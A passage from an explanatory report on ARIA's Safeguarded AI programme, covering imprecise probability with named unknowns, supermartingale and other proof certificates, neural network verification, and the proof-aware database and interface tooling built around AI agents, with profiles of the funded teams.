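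This requires them to restrict what the logic can express. The statement "a is certain or b is certain" is true if the opponent picks a and true if she picks b, but false if she mixes them evenly. An engineer would naturally reason that a statement which holds under each option holds overall, which is wrong in this case. To keep such reasoning valid, the logic excludes "or" and "there exists" from its statements about outcomes.

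What remains is strong enough for some difficult programs. One case study produces fair coin tosses from a biased coin while an opponent keeps changing the bias. The classic method is to toss twice, keep the first result if the two differ and start again if they agree. If heads has probability p, then heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability p(1 − p), so they are equally likely even if p changes between pairs. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that their protocol finishes with probability 1 and gives both results equally often. They also prove that a randomised solver for logic puzzles finishes even when an opponent picks some of its heuristics. Both programs are sequential, whereas Silva's award also aimed at concurrent ones.

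### A stuck valve that can't

Many of the unknowns in a world model can't react to anything. Suppose a valve has stuck, and nobody knows whether it is open or shut. The controller tosses a fair coin to choose between two routes for the water, one that overflows if the valve is open and one that overflows if it is shut. Whether the valve is open or shut, exactly one route overflows, so the risk of an overflow is 1/2.

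With convex sets, the answer depends on the order of the program's lines. If the valve comes before the coin toss, the calculation gives a risk of 1/2. If the coin toss comes first, the calculation lets each route overflow or not, independently of the other. It then includes the impossible case in which the valve is open for one route and shut for the other, and gives a risk anywhere from 0 to 1.

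Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, set out to remove this fault. They require that a programmer can swap two lines that don't use each other's results, delete a line whose result nobody uses, and move a line that occurs in both branches of an if-then-else to the front. Convex sets can't meet all these requirements. The trouble is that the program doesn't record whether two open choices concern the same unknown, so Liell-Cock and Staton give every unknown a name. For the valve, this makes the difference visible:

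```
                 one valve, v1            two valves, v1 and v2
coin is heads    overflow if v1 open      overflow if v1 open
coin is tails    overflow if v1 shut      overflow if v2 shut
risk             exactly 0.5              0 to 1
```

A bookkeeping device called a *graded monad* keeps names from clashing when two programs, each with its own names, are joined. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the range they get for a combined program lies inside the range that convex sets would give. They also prove that treating more programs as equal than their theory does would require either equating programs with different ranges or giving up one of the requirements.

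A tighter range is useful because a verifier given only "0 to 1" would reject an acceptable design. But a wrong name can lead it to accept an unsafe one. If a modeller gives one name to two valves that can stick separately, the proof will certify a risk of 0.5 for a system that might overflow every time. An auditor has to compare the names with the actual pipes, much as someone had to check the pumps' power supplies.

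The two papers treat the order of events differently, and both are right about their own cases. Swapping the lines is harmless when the unknown is a stuck valve, but wrong when it is an opponent who can see the coin. Liell-Cock and Staton say their requirements may matter less where an open choice represents a decision that a programmer will make later. A water network can have both stuck valves and attackers, so its world model would have to mark which unknowns can react.

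Their theory covers only finitely many outcomes and has no loops. They also leave open how to do statistical inference with it, which is harder than it may sound. Gürtler and Kaminski give a small program that shows why. A fair coin picks one of two branches. The first returns "yes" with probability 0.75. In the second, someone has two options:

- option A passes an observation half the time, and then returns "yes" half the time;
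- option B passes it 5 per cent of the time, and then returns "yes" 5 per cent of the time.

On its own, A is ten times as likely as B to give a "yes". In the whole program, however, choosing B makes "yes" more likely, with a probability of about 0.72 against 0.67 for A, because nearly every run through B fails the observation and is discarded, leaving mostly runs from the first branch. If "yes" stands for an accident, an engineer who looks for the worst case one component at a time will miss it. This is a problem for ARIA, which wanted people to be able to change one component without redoing the whole analysis. noDice avoids the error by searching the program as a whole, but it can't handle loops or unbounded numbers.

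### Ten projects and their skills

Ten of the theory projects rely mainly on this kind of work. The project statuses come from ARIA's list of Creators as of August 2026, which doesn't include the reasons some projects closed.

| Skill | Lead | Host | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program semantics | Sam Staton | University of Oxford | Active |
| Program semantics | Ohad Kammar | University of Edinburgh | Closed |
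| Diagrams for probability | Fabio Zanasi | University College London | Closed |
| Diagrams for probability | Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | Active |
| Behavioural distances | Filippo Bonchi | University of Pisa | Active |
| Types for quantitative analysis | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard | University of Kent | Active |
| Distributed systems | Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell University | Closed |
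| Distributed systems | Nobuko Yoshida | University of Oxford | Closed |
| Stochastic modelling and verification | Radu Calinescu | University of York | Active |
| Learning theory | Vanessa Kosoy | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Closed |

Staton's team was one of the larger ones, with eight people besides him. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* gives the project's dates as October 2024 to September 2026. Its listed aims for the first year are imprecise probability, random systems that change over time, and version control that takes account of what a model means.

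The papers on named unknowns and on demonic logic both acknowledge ARIA's funding, but they are weak evidence of what the awards produced. They first appeared in May and October 2024, and ARIA was due to notify the winners that July, so much of the work must already have been under way by then. ARIA did have an earlier influence, because Liell-Cock and Staton credit its 2023 and 2024 workshops with raising imprecise probability as a topic for discussion.

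Kammar's project concerned programs that handle functions as well as numbers. For example, a town's demand over a day is a function of time, and a modeller may be uncertain about the whole curve. In the standard mathematics of continuous probability, the functions between two spaces don't always form a space of the same kind, so some programs that pass functions around have no meaning in it. *Quasi-Borel spaces* are a replacement without this problem. Kammar planned to build a core language on them, with a syntax suited to type checking and version control, into which other teams could translate their own formalisms. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest that a similar approach might extend their work on named unknowns to functions.

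Zanasi and Sobocinski both wanted to reason about chance with string diagrams. According to ARIA's project descriptions, Zanasi was to find *complete* sets of rules for redrawing them. A set is complete if its rules can turn any diagram into any other that describes the same random process. He planned to use these rules to analyse graphical models, which show how random quantities depend on one another. Sobocinski planned to combine diagrams for probability with diagrams for first-order logic into a language for specifications, so that a single diagram could state a requirement such as "every pump has a backup that works with probability 0.99".

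Bonchi works on distances that measure how differently two systems behave. These matter whenever engineers replace a detailed model with a simpler one. Suppose no event's probability differs between the two models by more than 0.05 percentage points. If the simpler model gives a risk of 0.144 per cent, the detailed one gives at most 0.194 per cent, which still meets a limit of 0.2 per cent. With Sokolova and Vignudelli, Bonchi had already written out the algebraic laws of credal sets, which are convex sets of distributions, in *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (2018). For ARIA, he proposed to extend such distances to settings where one can't freely copy things. Copying is difficult with chance because tossing one coin and recording the result twice is different from tossing two coins.

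Rajani and Orchard wanted to put numerical bounds into a program's types, the labels that a compiler checks before the program runs. If a function's type shows that it uses at most 3 units of a resource, a program that calls it twice has a bound of 6, and the compiler rejects the program if the engineer allowed only 5. They planned to do this for probabilistic programs that take other programs as inputs, and to use it on machine-learning models.

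Yoshida's subject was communication between the parts of a distributed system. A *session type* specifies which messages two components may exchange and in what order. She planned to add probabilities to session types and define the result precisely using Petri nets with random events. A component that passes the type check would then be guaranteed to follow its protocol, without a separate proof.

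Kosoy applied open choice to the theory of learning. A conventional learner's hypotheses each give odds for everything it might see. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian* learners can also use hypotheses that leave some things open, much as the pump model leaves demand open. Her team aimed to prove bounds on such a learner's *regret*, which is how much it loses by having to learn what it could have known from the start. Liell-Cock and Staton thank her and a colleague, Alexander Appel, among others, for discussions about imprecise probability.

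Calinescu's project, ULTIMATE, comes closest to the statistician's skill. It is meant to combine chance, nondeterministic choice, discrete and continuous time, and partial observability in its models. It also uses both expert knowledge and data to estimate a model's probabilities. A range such as 0.01 to 0.05 for the probability of a pump failure has to come from this kind of estimation before any of the proofs can start.

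## Proof certificates and proof assistants

Once the world model and its probabilities are ready, the next step is to prove that a controller keeps the risk below the agreed limit. Dalrymple planned for an AI to find the proof certificate and for a small program to check it. ARIA's *Clarification questions*, a page of answers to applicants, explains that the AI may find no certificate or submit a wrong one, so researchers must make the checker *sound*, meaning it never accepts an invalid argument. A failed search then wastes time but can't lead anyone to believe something false about the model.

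Verification researchers often work on *decision procedures*, algorithms that always finish with a yes or a no. These exist only for restricted languages, and ARIA was willing to give them up for a more expressive language. It also didn't want to rely on people to write most of the proofs. Leaving the search for proofs to AI made new kinds of certificate practical. For example, a trained neural network can serve as one step of a proof, although no human could write its millions of numbers by hand.

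### A walker near a cliff

A walker stands 10 steps from a cliff edge. At each step she moves away from it with probability 0.6 and towards it with probability 0.4. How likely is she ever to reach the edge? Simulation can't fully settle this, because a walker who has survived a million steps might still turn back. A certificate can, and here it is a single formula:

```
V(x) = (2/3)^x              x = steps from the edge

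at the edge:     V(0) = 1
after one step:  0.6·V(x+1) + 0.4·V(x-1)
                   = V(x)·(0.6·2/3 + 0.4·3/2)
                   = V(x)·(0.4 + 0.6)
                   = V(x)
at the start:    V(10) = (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.017
```

The middle calculation shows that the expected value of V stays the same at every step, and this limits the risk of reaching the edge. If 10,000 such walkers set out, and each stops if she reaches the edge, their values of V add up to about 173 at the start, and the total stays at 173 on average however long they walk. Each walker at the edge contributes 1 to the total and nobody contributes less than zero, so on average at most 173 of them can be at the edge. The risk for each walker is therefore at most about 1.7 per cent.

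A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected value never rises. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) give the general rule, which they credit to Harold Kushner's 1965 work. If a quantity is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and has an expected value that does not rise inside that region, then its starting value is an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving that region.

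Suppose the AI had instead proposed (1/2)^x, which would falsely put the risk at 0.1 per cent. The checker would reject it because its expected value rises by 10 per cent at every step. The checker would accept (3/4)^x, whose expected value falls slightly, and the resulting bound of 5.6 per cent is true but loose.

Checking V took one line of algebra, but finding it was easy only with the idea of trying powers, r^x. That reduces the problem to solving 0.6r² − r + 0.4 = 0, which gives r = 1 and r = 2/3. For a power grid with thousands of variables, nobody knows in advance what form the formula should take.

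### True claims that nobody proves

A sound checker paired with an unreliable searcher will leave some true claims unproved. ARIA openly accepted this limitation and hoped that rapid progress in AI would keep it tolerable in practice.

An experiment that ARIA helped to fund shows how demanding automated proof can be, even on an easy problem. A gambler has £10. In each round she wins £1 with probability 0.51 and loses £1 with probability 0.49, and she stops only if she goes broke. Her exact chance of ruin is (49/51)^10, or about 0.670. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy wanted a program to prove a lower bound on this chance automatically.

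Their certificate has two parts. The first works like the cliff example and limits the chance that the gambler ever reaches some ceiling, such as £50. The second shows that a gambler who never reaches the ceiling must eventually go broke. Her distance from the ceiling shrinks by 2p a round on average and can't become negative, so the game has to end. Since the chance of reaching £50 is at most 0.38, the chance of ruin is at least 0.62. A ceiling of £100 raises this lower bound to 0.66, and £200 raises it to 0.6702.

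Those figures come from formulas that the three researchers wrote themselves. Their program had to search for formulas, and for the lower bound it searched only among polynomials. The researchers also ran it on a second problem, in which the gambler starts with £50 and has to reach £100 before falling below £10. The table gives the ranges the program proved, next to the exact answers from the textbook formula.

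| Degree of polynomial | Chance of ruin from £10 (exact: 0.670) | Seconds | Chance of reaching £100 first (exact: 0.828) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.380–0.671 | 8.6 | 0.610–1.000 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.545–0.671 | 9.9 | 0.709–0.974 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.601–0.671 | 24.0 | 0.776–0.908 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 0.621–0.671 | 88.2 | 0.807–0.880 | 59.0 |

The probability of ruin is at least 0.65, but the program couldn't prove this even at degree 5, and each extra degree took longer. Its upper bound on the probability is almost exact because it was allowed to use powers there. The difference between the two results came mostly from which expressions the program could search among.

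The program could also choose a controller's settings and prove a bound for them together. In five tests, it took between 0.7 and 13 seconds to find settings that met a required probability. One setting gave the gambler at least a 95 per cent chance of reaching £100 first. These are toy systems, and the main result is a theorem. It covers any specification whose truth depends only on the long run. A standard construction can put any specification in temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "always avoid the holes" or "keep returning to the charger", into this form. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy prove that, for any such specification, a suitable region like "below the ceiling" exists and can bring the bound as close to the true probability as desired.

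They describe their certificate as the first to give probability bounds for this whole class. A month later a different group, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), presented another certificate for the same class in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*. It also combines a safety part with a part about what must happen eventually. ARIA was therefore funding work at the front of an active field, where more than one team was working.

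### Why the call mentioned Lean

The theory call mentions Lean 4, a proof assistant. A person or an AI writes definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean's language, and a small core program checks every step. ARIA was not mainly looking for Lean programmers, because the formal criteria it wanted from applicants were only hoped-for theorems, clear enough for someone to encode in such a system, and it accepted informal criteria alongside them.

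The key step of the cliff example can illustrate the difference between stating a theorem and proving it. In Lean, it might look like this:

```
theorem walker_step (x : ℕ) :
    (3/5) * (2/3 : ℝ)^(x+2) + (2/5) * (2/3 : ℝ)^x
      = (2/3 : ℝ)^(x+1) := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing proof. An applicant needed to have thought clearly enough to write everything above that word, though not necessarily in Lean, and the project was to replace "sorry" with a proof. An aim such as "a better way to represent uncertainty" fails this test because nobody can say what theorem would count as success. ARIA suggested that a good proposal would give roughly equal space to its criteria, its own ideas and the weaknesses of alternative approaches.

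The call excluded software development, except for "experimental mathematics", theory developed inside a proof assistant, and early code that demonstrated a new idea. Researchers who worked in Lean could therefore apply, as could probabilists who had never used it. ARIA left the professional version of the checker to the tooling teams. Skill in writing machine-checked proofs became more important later, when ARIA put £22m into eight projects on AI-produced proofs about production software and hardware.

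Proof assistants and certificates complement each other. Kushner's rule needs to be proved only once, and a proof assistant is a good place to store that proof. Each new certificate then only has to meet the rule's conditions.

### Other certificates in the call

ARIA wanted the programme's language to support at least two kinds of certificate and to leave room for more. It listed several kinds without explaining them. A safety claim covers more situations than anyone could test, and the certificates differ mainly in how they show that the claim holds in all of them.

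*SMT solvers* look for numbers and other data that satisfy every constraint in a given list. To prove a claim, an engineer asks the solver for a counterexample. For the water pump, she would ask for a level of at most 4.98 metres, a rise of at most 0.02 metres and a new level above 5 metres. Adding the first two constraints gives a new level of at most 5 metres, so no counterexample exists, and the certificate records that addition. Real solvers produce far longer certificates. ARIA named two certificate formats, Alethe and LFSC, that let a separate program recheck the steps.

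*Positivstellensatz certificates* show that a polynomial is never negative in a given region. For example, 1 − x² is never negative when x is between 0 and 1, because it equals (1 − x) + x(1 − x) and neither term can be negative there. A checker only has to multiply out the brackets. The gambling program used a result of this kind, Handelman's theorem, to turn conditions on every possible fortune into a finite problem, which it gave to the SMT solver Z3.

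A *barrier function* separates the states a system can start in from the unsafe ones, and the system's dynamics prevent it from crossing the boundary. The weighted sum of water levels in the two-tank example works this way because it never exceeds 8 if it starts at 8 or less. With a *control* barrier function, the controller always has an action available that keeps the system on the safe side. When no simple formula works, researchers can train a neural network to be the barrier. Supermartingales serve a similar purpose for systems that involve chance, and the *reach-avoid* kind on ARIA's list also shows that the system reaches its goal.

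*Bound propagation* is a way to prove facts about a neural network. The pump's safety proof relied on the network always signalling "off" when the level was above 4.98 metres. There are infinitely many such levels, so they can't all be tested individually. A program instead takes the whole range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of possible outputs.

But these ranges are often too wide. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and output a + b. The specification requires the output to be at most 1.5.

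```
x from -1 to 1:      a ≤ 1,  b ≤ 1,  output ≤ 2    too high
 ├─ x from -1 to 0:  a = 0,  b ≤ 1,  output ≤ 1    accepted
 └─ x from  0 to 1:  a ≤ 1,  b = 0,  output ≤ 1    accepted
```

The first line fails because it allows for a and b both being large, which can't happen. Splitting the inputs at zero solves this. The diagram is a *branch-and-bound tree*, and it can serve as the certificate. A checker confirms that the branches cover every input and that the bound holds in each. But each unit like a or b is either on or off, so a tree with 30 undecided units could require about a billion branches.

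ARIA's list ends with *well-founded induction*, which relies on a quantity that falls at each step but can't fall for ever. Programmers use it to show that a loop stops, by finding a counter that goes down by one on each pass.

### The four projects

Four of the theory projects deal mainly with certificates and the verification of neural networks. ARIA's list of Creators gives their titles and status.

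| Lead | Host | Project | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirco Giacobbe | University of Birmingham | Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Active |
| Alessandro Abate | University of Oxford | SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs – Formal certification of AI agents in the world | Active |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | Universities of Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde | Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Active |
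| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification | Closed |

Giacobbe and Abate publish together, so their results are hard to divide between the two awards. ARIA also funds Giacobbe, with Pascal Berrang and Yang Zhang, to work on privacy-preserving verification in the sociotechnical area.

Giacobbe had already worked on using neural networks as certificates. In 2024 he published *Neural Model Checking* with Daniel Kroening and two others. The paper belongs to certificate learning, in which a program trains a candidate certificate and then tries to verify it. Researchers have since trained neural supermartingales for several kinds of task, such as reaching a target or staying stable. But according to *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026), nobody had a way to learn them from data for the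 whole of temporal logic as of May 2026.

Their paper proposes deriving candidate certificates from *value functions*, which AI developers already produce. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by collecting rewards, and its value function estimates how much reward it can still expect from each situation, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for ever once it reaches its goal, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 per cent. Being at the goal is then worth 100 points, being one step away 99, and being two steps away 98.01. Subtracting each value from 100 gives 0, 1 and 1.99. The result is never negative and falls as the robot gets closer to the goal, like the gambler's distance from the ceiling. Abate, Contro and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards and some limits on how long the agent can take, the same subtraction gives a valid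 certificate for any requirement in temporal logic that the agent meets with probability 1.

They tested this on a maze of 20 by 20 cells with walls and holes. A move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and slipped to each side one-sixth of the time. They wrote eight specifications, such as "reach zone b and never enter a hole", and paired each with one policy that satisfies it with certainty and one that doesn't. They then computed the value functions, converted them into certificates and checked the conditions in every situation the agent could reach. The certificates for all eight good policies passed, and those for all eight bad ones failed. PRISM, an established verification tool, independently calculated that the good policies satisfy their specifications with probability 1 and the bad ones with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83.

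This confirms the theorem but doesn't yet give engineers a new ability. PRISM could already handle a maze that small, and the researchers calculated the value functions exactly instead of learning them from experience. In a large or continuous system, a neural network would have to approximate the value function, and its errors could make the certificate invalid. The check would detect this, but Abate, Contro and colleagues leave open how to repair a certificate that fails. The method suits the programme's approach because a certificate that passes the check is valid however it was found. ARIA could therefore cancel the machine-learning area, which was supposed to search for certificates, without making this research pointless.

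Giacobbe and Abate's work requires knowledge of martingales, constraint solvers, and the automata that turn a temporal specification into something a program can track. These are established specialisms in verification. Agustín Martínez-Suñé, who co-wrote the maze paper with four others, is now the programme's Science and Technology Lead, so ARIA has drawn on the same small group for its own staff.

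A certificate can also be useful after deployment. If wind pushed the walker towards the cliff half the time, the expected value of V would rise by about 8 per cent a step, and someone watching V might notice that the model was wrong. But a single unlucky step raises V by half even when the model is right. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that distinguishes bad luck from a certificate that doesn't hold, and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. The paper leaves the response to an alarm for later work. It also reports that ChatGPT was used for theory and experiments as well as for writing, so AI is already helping with the specialists' part of the job.

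Komendantskaya and Atkey's project is about how to state what a network should do. In ordinary logic, outputs of 5.3 and 50 both break the rule "at most 5", with no difference between them. Training works better with a measure of how badly the network broke the rule, and a quantitative logic can supply one, such as the excess over 5, which is 0.3 for the first output and 45 for the second. Combining requirements is difficult, though. If the logic adds the violations together, writing the same requirement twice doubles its weight. If it counts only the largest violation, training ignores the smaller ones until the largest shrinks.

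Komendantskaya, Matthew Daggitt and others argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that their field increasingly needs researchers who study programming languages. The water pump's specification, for example, is in metres, but the network may receive rescaled numbers, and the training and verification tools may each need the requirement in a different form. All these versions must mean the same thing, and ensuring that they do is a familiar problem for people who design languages and compilers.

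Gogioso's project was about how much computation tensor contraction takes. Tensor contraction means multiplying and summing large arrays of numbers, and the order of the steps can greatly change the amount of work. To apply two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices to a list of 1,000 numbers, a computer can multiply the matrices together first, which takes about a billion multiplications, or apply them to the list one after the other, which takes two million and gives the same answer. ARIA lists the project as closed and gives no account of its results. The theory call had asked for a language that could reason about the inside of a network with 100 million parameters, and computing resources still limit such work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, report that standard bound-propagation software has to fit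 a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds into the memory of one processor. They used two techniques from training large AI models to spread the load over several processors.

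## Software engineers and interface designers for the tooling

The theory teams define languages, and ARIA told them to leave most of the software to others. But engineers can't use a certificate until a program can store it, find the model it belongs to and check it. In February 2025, ARIA issued a joint call for people to write that program's backend and human-computer interfaces.

ARIA mainly wanted software development organisations that were strong in mathematics for the backend and in design for the interfaces. The ideal applicant had already built bespoke software for several groups of users with different needs. ARIA ruled out products that wrap a language model for one industry, as well as any safety work without formal, quantitative guarantees. It did not expect any single applicant to have every skill and hoped to assemble the full set from a small number of teams. It also expected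 some winners to start short-handed, and relied partly on their ability to hire in the first months.

The code had to be open, as in the rest of Technical Area 1. ARIA reasoned that several countries might one day use the toolkit to check each other's claims about AI systems, and nobody would trust a checker they couldn't inspect.

### What the backend has to do

The first job was to write a requirements document with the theory Creators. ARIA warned that some requirements would become clear only during the work. A backend engineer therefore has to understand papers on double categories well enough to ask what needs storing, and then design software that can still work if the definitions change.

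If someone connects a tank's level, in metres, to an input that expects a flow in cubic metres a minute, the type checker should reject the connection. Compilers do this for ordinary code, but this checker must do it for models that mix several kinds of mathematics, so the work calls for people who have built compilers or proof assistants.

Proof checking is harder because ARIA wanted the backend to accept many formats. These include most of the certificates described in the previous section, Lean 4, eRHL (a logic for comparing two randomised programs), and any new formats from the theory teams. An engineer who connects these formats must make sure that a statement proved in one means the same in another. For example, a solver may use exact numbers, while the controller runs on a chip that rounds them. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, but in the usual computer arithmetic the sum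 is very slightly higher. A level proved never to pass 0.3 could therefore still pass it on the chip. For this reason, ARIA considered also asking the backend teams to turn a verified neural network into a program that computes exactly the function in the proof.

The security work needs specialists too. A detailed model of a real power grid would be useful to an attacker, so ARIA asked for strong encryption of models in storage and in transit. It also asked for permissions based on *capabilities*, which are unforgeable tokens that each let the holder do one particular thing. For example, an engineer could give an AI agent a token for editing the pump model without letting it read the rest of the network.

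The most unusual item was fast code for category theory on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Joining two models means deciding which of their parts are the same. Suppose one model has junctions 1, 2 and 3, another has junctions 4 and 5, and an engineer marks 3 and 4 as the same place. The joined network has four junctions, and every pipe that ended at 4 must now end at 3. Category theorists call this kind of gluing a *colimit*. A GPU can renumber a million pipes in parallel, but chains of matches are harder to handle. If 3 is the same as 4 and 4 is the same as 9, the program may need several rounds to merge all three into one junction. Few programmers know both the definition of a colimit in a double category and how to make a GPU compute one quickly.

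### Two good edits that make a bad model

ARIA also wanted a version control system built on database theory. Most programmers use Git, which tracks changes to text files, but this approach falls short for models.

A file gives a pump's maximum flow as 5 and the town's demand as 3, in the same units. The maximum flow must be at least the demand. Asha learns that the pump is weaker than labelled and lowers the maximum flow in the file to 3. Meanwhile, Ben gets a new population forecast and raises the demand to 4.

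| Version | Maximum flow | Demand | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting file | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Asha's copy | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Ben's copy | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Merged file | 3 | 4 | No |

Git compares each copy with the version they both started from. It looks at where the text changed and does not check the rule. If the two numbers are in different parts of the file, Git keeps both changes and reports no problem. If they are on neighbouring lines, it reports a conflict for a person to resolve, but it would do the same for two harmless edits.

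Storing the model as objects (a pump with a flow, a town with a demand) lets the backend record which rules read which values. Merging the objects field by field still produces a flow of 3 and a demand of 4. But the backend can then recheck every rule that reads a changed value, find that 3 is less than 4, and name the broken rule and the two edits that broke it. Ammann asks for this in her May 2026 thesis, where she says a merge conflict should identify the violated constraint.

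Software teams already catch such errors by running automatic tests on the merged file, and that would work here. The argument for a new backend depends on scale. If a model has 10,000 rules and each takes a second to check, testing everything after a merge takes almost three hours. If only 20 rules read the changed values, checking those takes 20 seconds. Three hours might be tolerable for a human team that merges twice a day, but it would be unworkable for a thousand agents merging all the time.

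### Redesigning the tools around AI agents

The 2025 call already mentioned AI assistants, and ARIA compared part of the backend to Cursor and Windsurf, two programs for writing code with AI. In her thesis, Ammann plans the whole backend around AI agents. When she became director, ARIA said on its programme page that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change. The new requirements may therefore be more a change of emphasis than new instructions to the teams.

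She wants database writes to be *proof-aware*. Databases have long rejected entries that break simple rules, such as an order from a customer who doesn't exist. But a database can't determine on its own whether a change keeps the yearly risk of a dry tank below some limit. The agent making the change would have to submit a proof with it, and the backend would store the change only if a checker accepted the proof. Every theorem in the store would then be true, provided the checker and its axioms are sound.

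In the pump example, a proof that Asha's edit is safe relies on the demand being 3. Ben's edit removes that fact, so the backend must mark her proof as out of date even though nobody has edited her pump. To do this, it has to record which facts each proof used. That record also lets it accept new facts without rechecking the whole database, as Ammann requires.

Checking speed matters because agents work by proposing a step, seeing whether it passes and trying again. Suppose 1,000 agents each submit a step that takes a tenth of a second to check. A checker that handles one step at a time needs 100 seconds, while most of the agents wait. Ammann wants many checks to run in parallel, possibly on the same machines as the language models that write the proofs.

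She also wants each agent to work on its own copy of the data and send its changes to the others later, so that no agent waits for the network. This is difficult to combine with the guarantee. Asha's and Ben's copies are each valid, and neither computer can detect a problem until the copies are combined. A central database would have caught the problem by rejecting whichever edit came second, but everyone would have had to queue. Without one, the merge itself has to count as a write that needs a proof, and the two versions must stay on separate branches until someone supplies it. Some edits can skip this step. Raising the flow or lowering the demand can never break the rule, as long as other people's edits also only raise the flow or lower the demand. Distinguishing such edits from risky ones requires someone who knows database theory.

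Ammann acknowledges that her design draws on decades of work in distributed databases, version control, proof assistants, compilers and category theory. She is betting that these can now be combined, but specialists in these fields define success differently. Engineers of distributed data often count a merge as correct if every copy ends up the same. By that standard, a merge that leaves every computer with a flow of 3 and a demand of 4 is correct, even though the flow falls short of the demand.

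### Designing for the people who check

Ammann argues for investing in interfaces because, once a machine checks the proofs, most of the remaining mistakes will be in the specifications and assumptions. In the pump example, if someone wrote the average demand into the rule, the proof would pass, but the taps would still run dry when demand doubled each morning.

*Elicitation* means getting the right rule from people who have never written one formally. A water engineer may not be able to write a formula, but she can answer a concrete question, such as whether the tank may drop below 1 metre while the fire brigade is using it. *Auditing* means checking the rule after someone has written it as a specification. The interface might show the engineer a simulated day that satisfies the specification, and if she isn't happy with that day, the specification is wrong. ARIA also wanted displays for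 monitoring a running system, and tools for revising a specification after someone finds a counterexample.

Overseeing agents is a newer problem. If agents make 5,000 changes overnight and 12 of them alter an assumption or a safety limit, the engineer needs to see those 12 first, along with where each came from. She also has to trust the software that picks them out. A mechanical test, such as whether a change touches the specification, seems safer than asking another AI which changes are important.

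The ARIA interview *HASH* (2026) describes some of this work. HASH is a software company that designs interfaces for the programme and also runs an applications project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, explained that a supply chain may look like a 10-step process but turn out to have 50 steps and 20 branches, with much of the knowledge only in people's heads. His team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ciaran Morinan, the chief technology officer, found that even colleagues on the programme could use "model" or "specification" for a while before noticing that they meant completely different things. Much of the skill here is in interviewing, which training in mathematics or visual design does not guarantee.

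ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from other Creators, which makes sense for tools that mathematicians and programmers will use every day. These reviews are a weaker test of whether a water engineer could spot a bad specification, because few Creators have a similar background. HASH's pilots with companies could provide better evidence of that.

### The teams

In August 2026, ARIA's list of Creators named the theory teams but no tooling teams. Two tooling teams can be identified with confidence from interviews and their own announcements, and a third is likely. ARIA had planned for three to six, so there may be others.

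**HASH** has existed since 2019. Its main product combines an organisation's scattered data into one connected graph, and Vilkinsons says people sometimes compare it to an open-source Palantir. Its interface project for ARIA is called UHURA, after the translator in *Star Trek*. In HASH's own *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Vilkinsons writes that the company leads the whole interface area. He lists several pieces of software:

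- hgres, a database engine that records where each fact came from and how it changed over time;
- HashQL, a language for querying such data;
- SemType, a public registry of agreed meanings for data, which could help with the trouble over "model";
- Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets.

He also mentions Brunch, through which HASH studies how people and agents write and audit formal models together. According to Vilkinsons, Ammann's requirements closely match what HASH had been building for years. He has an interest in saying so, and he describes hgres as existing technology. The list is therefore better evidence of what HASH brought to the programme than of what it has built with ARIA's money.

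**Ink & Switch** is a research lab whose members helped start the *local-first* movement and coined its name. Local-first software keeps the main copy of a document on the user's own device and exchanges changes with other people's copies, which is how Ammann wants agents to work. The lab also developed Automerge, a software library for merging such copies, which is on Ammann's reading list. *Introducing GAIOS* presents the lab's project for the programme and the new staff working on it, so at least one team hired as ARIA had expected.

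GAIOS uses Keyhive, the lab's new system for controlling access without a central server. This is the same kind of hard problem as the pump. If Asha removes Ben from a project while Ben, offline, is inviting a third person, the software needs a rule for whether the newcomer may stay. The lab's listing on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, is titled *collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding ai* and describes auditable, end-to-end encrypted data structures protected with capabilities. A further part, Clearcut, would give the programme's mathematicians new tools for working together. Because a server can't read an end-to-end encrypted model, it can't check proofs about it, so the checking has to happen on the machines of people and agents who hold the keys.

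The third team is likely **Obsidian Systems**, which advertises a combination of type theory, category theory, formal methods and production software. That is almost the profile ARIA wanted for the backend. Its earlier projects include a memory controller for neural-network hardware, written in the programming language Haskell. The company describes its AI safety work as software that lets technical teams run and inspect new safety methods.

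The company also hosts a copy of geolog, a project that several of the programme's researchers share. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) calls some of the project's goals ambitious and some of its theses controversial. Geolog is based on geometric logic, which has "and", "or" and "there exists", but no negation. This logic can express rules such as "every pump has a power supply, and each supply is either the grid or a generator". A procedure called the *chase* applies such rules to a set of data. If the data contains a pump with no supply, the chase adds an unnamed supply, then considers separately the cases where it is the grid and where it is a generator. Filling in a database and drawing a logical conclusion thus become the same operation, similar to how Ammann wants to unify constraint checking and proof checking.

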